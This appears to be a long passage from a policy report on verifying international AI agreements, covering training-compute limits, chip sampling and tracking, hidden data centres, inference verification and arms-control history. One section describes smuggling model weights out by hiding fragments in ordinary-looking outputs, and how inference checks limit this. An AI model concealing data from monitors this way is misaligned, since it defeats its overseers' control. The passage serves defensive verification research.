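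A declared training run is easier to check because the owner can record the data and settings and save copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy. If the owner saves the weights every hour, a two-week run has 336 intervals, and repeating ten of them takes less than 3 per cent of the original computing.

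Even two honest runs will not give exactly the same results, because of tiny differences in how the hardware performs each calculation. Inspectors therefore have to accept a small discrepancy, and researchers have already found ways to fake records that pass early versions of this test. Demanding an exact match would leave less room for cheating. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a verification system that owners could fit quickly to existing data centres. In the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one reader explains that exact matching would require every piece of software involved to give identical results each time. Much of that software belongs to vendors who don't share the code, and any update could break the match. These problems would affect honest developers as much as cheats.

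Finally, the inspectors add up the declared work and check whether it explains all the computing the site did. Suppose it accounts for 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same gap would hardly matter, because 1,000 chips would need 79 years to reach it.

If inspectors cannot settle their doubts, cutting the site's power can make it safe. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort for this task. It is reliable because all the chips are in one place and an inspector can easily confirm that they are off. But the agreement is supposed to let people keep using existing AI, and often having to switch off data centres would defeat that purpose.

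Some people think a limit on training would be easier to verify than it looks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside each laboratory's staff, question them and examine the equipment. It compares running an unapproved training job under those conditions to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so auditors would have plenty of records to check.

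This is convincing for a large company whose staff have not planned to deceive anyone, because it would be very difficult to rewrite months of logs consistently while hundreds of colleagues carry on working. It is less convincing for a government project that expects inspectors from the start, because its managers could keep the forbidden work out of the logs or do it elsewhere.

### How many chips to sample

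A country may have millions of chips, and inspectors cannot examine them all. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how they could rely on a random sample. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and a *hash* of that copy. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same code. The owner would keep the copy, and the inspectors would later collect the hash.

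An inspector checks a chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes stored on it. The owner then has to show which training run produced each hash. One chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose that run.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a violation and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. The chance that any one of them is innocent is 1 − f, so the chance that they all are is (1 − f)ⁿ, and therefore:

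- chance of catching the violation = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips took part and inspectors examine 300, their chance of catching the violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A chip may have taken part without saving a snapshot, so Shavit multiplies f, the share of chips that took part, by the chance that such a chip saved at least one. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in a month is 95 per cent, and examining 300 chips then catches the violation 94 per cent of the time.

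The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on the share that took part in the training run, not on the total. If 1 per cent took part, 300 inspections work as well for ten million chips as for 100,000. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors need a larger sample to catch it. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days takes about 320 H100s. In a country with 100,000 chips, that is 0.32 per cent, and inspectors need to sample about 930 chips for a 95 per cent chance of catching the run. The world has an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If they were all as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to sample about 190,000 for the same chance of catching that run. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 320,000 chips, they would need to sample only about 190.

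Even the larger estimates of the inspection staff needed are affordable. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days, with a probability of 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed that there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. Under the same assumptions, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors, which is still a small workforce compared with the industry they would monitor.

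The calculation guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the chosen threshold, so inspectors would have to set the threshold at half the legal limit or less. The harder problem is that nobody has built the system, which Shavit presents as a design with open problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the security features that the logging needs. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its protections, so inspectors have to check for tampering and cannot just read the logs remotely. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and until software can reliably recognise that work, some chips would have to stay outside the scheme.

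Faked training records are also a danger. Shavit doesn't claim to have a secure test for them, but he notes that inspectors have an advantage because the owner has to commit to a record before learning how they will test it. Inspectors can also keep some of their methods secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A government might well be able to fool every published test but still hesitate to bet on fooling the secret ones.

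### Six layers of checks

If inspectors rely on one method, a cheat can concentrate on its weaknesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore looked for methods that fail in different ways in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and grouped the most promising methods into six layers. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify an agreement on its own.

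| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Limited versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs more research, then manufacture and installation |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers compare them with the declared work | Needs more research, then manufacture and installation |
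| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and surveillance | In use for other treaties |

The three layers that rely on people are available today, but the three that rely on equipment are not yet dependable. Baker and colleagues don't estimate how many years the equipment would take to become dependable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made", including the time to build and install special verification hardware.

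Little serious effort had gone into the technology when that estimate appeared. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million for one of the leading hardware designs in 2024, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work the following year. A single large data centre can cost several thousand times as much. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described those working on the technology as a small group of engineers. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, reported that the methods varied in maturity and needed further research and testing. The estimate's "few years" are therefore probably still ahead.

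Security features inside the chips could in principle give the most exact picture of what the chips are running, because they can measure it directly. But they also have the worst security record. Researchers working alone and on small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. MIRI also warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the world's entire stock would cost about $600 billion.

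Taps and sensors avoid this expense because owners can add them to chips they already have, but their measurements are imprecise. Keeping the error small might require a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained.

Baker and colleagues accept some imprecision because they focus on large projects, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the MIRI draft allows. Network taps and features in the chips might also work at a smaller scale, but sensors probably would not. A state enforcing the draft's ceiling would therefore need better equipment than most of this research aims to produce.

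The human layers of verification benefit from the number of people involved in big AI projects, any of whom could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. The human layers can also expose attempts to cheat the equipment, since somebody has to design a compromised chip or tamper with a meter.

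Nobody knows how reliably whistleblowers would expose a secret government programme, since the government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Whistleblowers would also risk prison, and a reward may not make up for that. Whistleblowing will also become a weaker safeguard as AI takes over more of the work, because a secret project will need fewer people.

### What the inspected side fears to reveal

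The most valuable secret in a data centre is the weights of its best model, which a thief could copy and run. The training data and code come next, because they would help a rival build its own model. Chatbot services also store their users' private conversations. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore defines verification as confirming claims about an AI system without exposing proprietary information or weakening the system's security.

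An owner also has reason to fear the inspectors' equipment, because a meter or network tap made by a rival state could contain a hidden transmitter or a switch that disables the site in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, publish it, watch its manufacture and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

Even a list of data centres could be used to choose military targets. This risk need not prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

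To protect the owner's secrets, Shavit proposes a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside. The owner first hands over only hashes of the training record. Later the owner loads the real record into the cluster, which confirms that it matches the hashes, repeats the chosen pieces of training and runs any agreed tests on the model. Only the verdict leaves the cluster, so the inspectors never see the weights. Because the owner has already handed over the hashes, it cannot substitute a different record after learning which pieces the inspectors have chosen. If the owner doesn't want foreigners in the building, workers can remove the sampled chips and take them to a neutral site.

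Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips to test AI confidentially. But those partners had no reason to attack each other's equipment, whereas American and Chinese intelligence agencies would.

An agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on the methods that are ready now, such as resident inspectors, interviews and access to internal logs. These reveal the most about a laboratory's work, while methods designed to protect its secrets still need development. Each side would therefore have to decide that the danger from AI was worse than letting its rival learn a good deal about its research.

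### Following every new chip

Tracking new chips is the most promising of the three tasks because so few companies can make them. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. This *high-bandwidth memory* is stacked in layers to deliver data quickly, and only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

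A monitoring body could therefore station people at a handful of factories and register every chip as it leaves the production line. In Shavit's version, the register tracks each chip through cutting, packaging, transport and sale, and its last holder is responsible if it disappears. Random inspections later check that the registered owner still has it.

Inspectors can also check different suppliers' records against one another. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose the memory makers' records show five million stacks sent for H100s, while the processor factory reports making 900,000 chips. Those chips would use only 4.5 million stacks, so inspectors would want to know whether the other half a million were scrapped, are in storage, or went into 100,000 unreported chips.

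Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for the next few years. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't currently feasible, because it would be too large and complicated. If tracking failed, the parties could stop production altogether, as the MIRI draft requires at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor.

The geography is convenient, but it makes the politics harder. The companies are all in the United States or in places that depend heavily on its protection, so China would be accepting a system controlled mainly by its rival and that rival's allies. China also makes AI chips, and it would have to open those factories to inspectors. Both sides would presumably insist on having their own people at every site.

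Thefts and diversions of chips matter more when the limit on training compute is low. The 320 H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days fit in 40 ordinary servers, which could go missing from a shipment without anyone outside the company noticing for some time. That probably couldn't happen with the 320,000 needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. When an agreement takes effect, each party will declare most of its data centres, and the others will wonder what it has left out. If the tracking works, inspectors have to find the undeclared chips only once, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards.

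Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owner, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and one owner is very unlikely to have all of them.

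Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the chips, or some three million, but it looked only for large, visible sites, and an intelligence agency could find more.

Satellites can find many of the remaining large sites. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, normally has cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Smaller data centres are hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings, whether by satellite or from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and millions of other businesses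 use as much power.

The limit of 10 megawatts is far from certain, because it rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, but those four had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample does not show whether the program would find a site of five or eight megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the secret methods of intelligence agencies, might find smaller sites. The study also provides little evidence about owners who are trying to avoid discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out such owners hiding sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

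How much this matters depends on the ceiling. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days:

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Would satellites find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years | Probably not |
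| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |

To enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would need to find sites with about 100,000 chips, and they would have a good chance of doing so. For a ceiling of 10²⁴, they would need to find sites with 1,000 chips or fewer. They couldn't rely on satellites for that and would need defectors, informants, sales records and luck. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden capacity would be the first of the three tasks to become unmanageable as the ceiling falls.

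MIRI could reply that breaking its limit is not yet a catastrophe. It set the limit low to leave a margin, so a hidden site that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has broken the treaty without building a superintelligence. That is a fair point, so inspectors should care more about how far a secret site can exceed the limit than about whether it can exceed it at all. In nine months, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only a fifth of what Grok 4 took, but it is close to the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A site at the limit of what satellites can find might therefore be able to train a model close to the best of 2026, if its staff knew the methods. The amount of computing needed to train such a model is also still falling.

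Assembling experts and methods in secret is harder than it appears from the table, and a hidden site of that size would need builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers who all keep quiet. Inspectors could also use the register to ask every known buyer to show them its chips. This becomes harder with every year of unrecorded sales, so even governments unsure whether they will ever want a limit have a reason to start the register now.

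## Can a ban on particular uses be verified?

A register of the world's AI chips would help much less with a ban on uses. Inspectors could know where every chip is, and even which model it runs, without knowing what people ask the model to do. A forbidden request needs only a few chips and can take only seconds, and the same model may otherwise do lawful work.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a similar asymmetry in nuclear arms control as an example. A ban on producing bomb material is fairly easy to check because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they make the material slowly. Turning the material into a bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. A limit on AI training resembles the ban on producing the material, and a ban on particular uses resembles a ban on building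 the bomb.

### A weapon's autonomy can be a setting

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. This was awkward but manageable, because the complete missiles differed physically in a way that an instrument could measure.

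Two armed drones may have the same airframe, camera, computer and explosives and differ only in whether their software requires an operator's approval before each strike. This requirement may be set by a single line in a settings file. The owner could change it by radio, on a thousand drones at once, the day after an inspector read it. The software might also require approval only while the drone has a radio link, and let it attack without approval when the link fails. Such a drone would pass a demonstration with the link working but break the ban once an enemy jammed the link.

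Inspectors of weapons programmes can still establish some facts. A drone with no radio receiver cannot receive anyone's approval after launch, so inspectors can tell from its hardware that it is autonomous. They could also measure how long a weapon can stay in the air, read its operators' manuals and watch exercises. A treaty that limited flight time or required a radio link would therefore be easier to check than one that required human control, but further from what supporters of a treaty want.

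The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's counting and capping to AI, a general-purpose technology. The objection is too strong for limits on training, since inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to answer for bans on particular uses.

### What each check can establish

Inspecting weapons is one of six available checks. Open-weight models affect all six, because a user who has downloaded a model can run it without going through a company.

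| Check | What it can show | What it misses | If the user runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' records | What customers asked and what the model answered | What customers did with the answers | Only the user has records |
| Identity checks on customers | Who holds an account | What the customer wants it for | Anyone can download the files without an account |
| Tests of which model ran | That declared output came from an approved model | The purpose of the output, and any undeclared output | Easy on declared chips, because inspectors have the same files; no help on others |
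| Inspection of weapons programmes | Hardware, procedures and behaviour in exercises | Settings that the owner changes later | No supplier can refuse the work or report it |
| Whistleblowers | What a project is really for | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Fewer outsiders know about the project |
| Investigation after an incident | What happened, if records survive | Violations that cause no visible harm | Investigators have no supplier to question |

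Providers' records are the most useful of these for catching ordinary criminals. A company could notice that one customer had asked how to grow a pathogen, then how to dry it, and then how to spread it through the air. A careful customer would divide the questions among several accounts and companies, so that each account's record showed only questions a student might ask. Identity checks make this harder, but they don't reveal why a customer is asking. The Soviet Union once ran a weapons programme disguised as a pharmaceutical company, and such a programme would pass these checks.

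### Proving which model ran

The most technical of the checks is also the newest. It tests whether a provider's output really came from the model the provider declared.

The software that runs a language model chooses among the possible next tokens using random-looking numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a *seed*. If the provider discloses the seed, an inspector with the same model can work out which token the software should have picked each time. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the inspector already has all of it and can process many tokens at once.

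As with repeated training runs, even an honest provider's output won't match the inspector's exactly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where one didn't, they measured how much higher the inspector's copy of the model scored its own token than the provider's, and averaged this over many tokens. With only 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to save money. It was worse at detecting a slight increase in the randomness of one model's token choices when the provider and the inspector used different chips.

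A mathematical proof would avoid rerunning the model, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) to prove a single token of a small model's output.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used a similar method against theft. Someone who controls a server could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding small pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the information sent. They calculate that stealing a large model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The scheme needs separate, isolated computers to do the checking, and it doesn't help if the model is designed to reveal its own weights. It could support a use ban by making it harder to move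 a monitored model somewhere unmonitored.

Neither method reveals what the output is for. An approved model passes the test whether it writes a list of bombing targets or a shopping list. The test is more useful if the parties turn the ban on a use into a rule about models, for example by allowing only versions trained to refuse help with biological weapons. If a provider secretly retrained a model to remove those refusals, its choice of tokens should change and the test should detect it. But the checking computers have to process the customers' questions as well as the answers. A bank might accept that, but an army planning an operation would not. The test also cannot check text that the provider never hands over.

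### After a strike

Investigators know where to look, but they need whoever holds the records to cooperate. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that traced the strike to Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets, which still listed the school as a military site.

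Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, which was one of the most closely examined of the war. In June, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web. A foreign investigator trying to show that no human had approved the target would know even less.

### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, shows what can happen when a ban has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, over a debunked claim about laboratories in Ukraine.

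The Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme became the largest in history. Its main organisation was Biopreparat, a civilian company founded in 1973 that made medicines and vaccines. According to the Federation's *Biopreparat*, the company had about forty research and production sites, and its staff were divided roughly evenly between developing weapons and working on cures. An inspector who visited at random would have had a good chance of meeting someone doing real medical research.

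Other governments learned the full extent of the programme only after two insiders defected, according to the University of Kent's *Biopreparat*. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992 (University of Maryland, 2019). They revealed, among other things, that the Soviet military had mass-produced smallpox as a weapon. This is the best evidence that whistleblowers can expose what inspectors cannot, but the first defected 16 years after Biopreparat was founded. Even Biopreparat's own scientists learned some of the plans only because military colleagues let them slip, according to a history published by the National Defense University.

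Talks on adding inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The members are still discussing compliance and verification. After their August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

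The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its checks are of three types:

- **Declarations.** Each member reports its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle listed chemicals above set quantities.
- **Routine inspections.** OPCW staff visit the declared sites, measure stocks, take samples and compare the results with the declarations.
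- **Challenge inspections.** Any member can demand one of these short-notice visits anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with the complaint.

By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the inspectors' supervision. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a visit that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser and invited a demand in return.

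The inspections also did not stop every violation. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and its air force later dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists, because factories and waterworks use it in enormous quantities, but the treaty forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The OPCW could not have prevented those attacks by counting chlorine cylinders, but it later used samples, bomb fragments and witness accounts to establish who was responsible.

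### Which of them AI resembles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects such agreements. The two features that matter most are how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions and how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what AI negotiators could learn from arms control, repeats Vaynman and Volpe's contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and has no civilian purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

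Training a frontier model resembles chemical production in that it takes place at large sites with few suppliers, and inspectors can compare declared quantities with measured ones. Using a model is more like biological work. Someone with one copy of the weights can make as many more as they like, much as a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample. Model use and biological work can both take place inside ordinary civilian businesses, and in both fields defensive work closely resembles prohibited work. For example, a team testing whether a model can attack a power grid has to try to make it do so.

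A ban on autonomous weapons could be partly verified. Inspectors could count a large fleet of drones as they would a stockpile. But the software setting that makes a drone autonomous leaves a trace only if somebody keeps a log, unlike nerve agent, which a chemist can detect in soil weeks after an attack.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments may not agree to inspections, even if inspections work better than trust. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests, but inspections were the main obstacle. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Moscow feared that they would spy.

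The argument narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. According to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), the United States had first insisted on 12 to 20 and then mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had offered two to four, which Kennedy denied. Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev replied that inspections weren't really necessary and that he was allowing two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement.

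By April the West was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. In a joint letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota spread over several years. One newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put it at 30 inspections, a little over four a year. UK Parliament's *Nuclear Tests* records a British member of parliament pointing out that a Pentagon official had already told the Senate that six a year would be enough.

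None of this produced a deal. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where states could detect them from outside. Underground tests stayed legal, and both countries continued them for decades. The parties to an AI agreement could easily do the same, limiting training, which they can partly watch from outside, and leaving military uses unrestricted because checking them would require inspectors.

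### When openness is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that disputes like this one are the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors see things that would help their own side in a war, so even a state that means to comply has reason to limit what they see. Without that risk, such a state could let them see everything, so fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that wants to be sure it doesn't. In any period an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and a success becomes obvious to everyone. If it fails, the inspectors detect it with probability τ. The rival therefore learns of the cheating with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps its promise if:

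- (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

S is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most the agreement can offer for compliance. G is how much better off a cheating side would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so inspectors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapons are more valuable, with G = 90, inspectors need at least a 78 per cent chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

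The *security requirement* also sets a maximum for τ. More access raises τ but reveals more about the inspected state's defences, and beyond the maximum the other side would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this danger a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

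Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as a sign of guilt. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams while it was helping his opponents plot against him. The United States invaded in 2003, partly to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

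Britain faced a less deadly version of the problem between the world wars, when it resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count without inspectors.

The danger that inspections will reveal information useful to an enemy looks severe for military AI. To confirm that a drone waits for human approval, inspectors would need to see its software, its radio links and how its operators work. An enemy who knew the radio link could jam it, and one who knew how the software recognises a tank could build decoys. Even confirming that the drone waits would help an enemy. If every strike needs an approval that takes twenty seconds, a target that moves every fifteen seconds is safe. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who apply this argument to military AI, add that states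 have still sometimes managed to limit weapons.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how a ban can be verified with limited access. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The two sides agreed on more limited checks, including a sensor at one Soviet plant that showed only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. An equivalent for drones might be a sealed recorder that stores the time of each human approval to fire. Investigators would open it only after a disputed strike. The recorder would have to resist tampering by the army that owned it, and it would show only that somebody had pressed a button, not whether they had judged the target.

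### Daley's three warnings

Daley takes up Coe and Vaynman's argument as the first of three warnings. He writes that proof of compliance also reveals secrets. For example, records that show how much a data centre computed may also show how quickly a country could mobilise its chips for war. His test case is an agreement to declare large training runs, but the warnings apply at least as strongly to bans on particular uses.

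His second warning, that better monitoring can mean better spying, draws on Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). An AI system that can find violations in many records can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from them. A state has to consider what its rival could learn from the records today and what a future AI could extract from stored copies.

The third warning, based on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. During the test-ban talks, experts correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern, but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Nobody could settle how much risk was acceptable by measurement, just as nobody had arrived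 at the figures of three and seven that way.

Daley's main point is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He suggests designing monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm exactly what information leaves the site, and having both sides test the equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

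A ban on particular uses is harder to verify than a limit on training. Inspectors checking a training limit can learn much from numbers, such as chips, hours and operations. To check a use, they often have to read what people asked the model and what it replied, which is the same text the inspected party wants to keep secret.

### Bans without inspectors

Supporters of use bans reply that a ban can do a lot of good without verification. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile but still recommend that willing states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers.

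Wan and colleagues take as their model the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The states behind the ban agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that nobody had a veto, and included campaign groups. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty still made using them harmful to a state's reputation, which it had not been before. That did not stop Lithuania, worried about Russia, from leaving the treaty in 2025.

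CNAS, an American think tank, said in 2022 that states can restrain each other without a written agreement. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has largely held without inspectors. But armies had little need for those lasers, whereas they increasingly want autonomous drones.

Domestic law can supply some of the missing enforcement. If a treaty obliges its members to make a banned use a crime, their own police can search offices, seize records and question staff more freely than any government would allow foreign inspectors to. The European Union's fines put similar pressure on companies that want access to its market. These methods work against firms, criminals and officials acting on their own. They would not have worked against Biopreparat, because the Soviet government would have had to prosecute a program it was running itself.

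The case for bans without verification is therefore strongest where victims can see the violation. People refused a service because of a social score can complain and sue, and an app that makes fake nude images from photographs has to advertise to find customers. A model that helps a state laboratory design a pathogen has no customers, and it has no victims until someone releases the pathogen. The same is true of software that could launch nuclear missiles without a human order. Without inspectors, a ban on such uses would mainly bind governments that would have complied anyway.

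## Would rival states join, and would they comply?

Inspections can make cheating riskier, but governments will sign an agreement and keep to it only if they expect to do better inside it than outside.

### What each side would give up

The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year later, the AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months. Officials who expect AI to start improving itself soon may think that even six months will decide who controls the result. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

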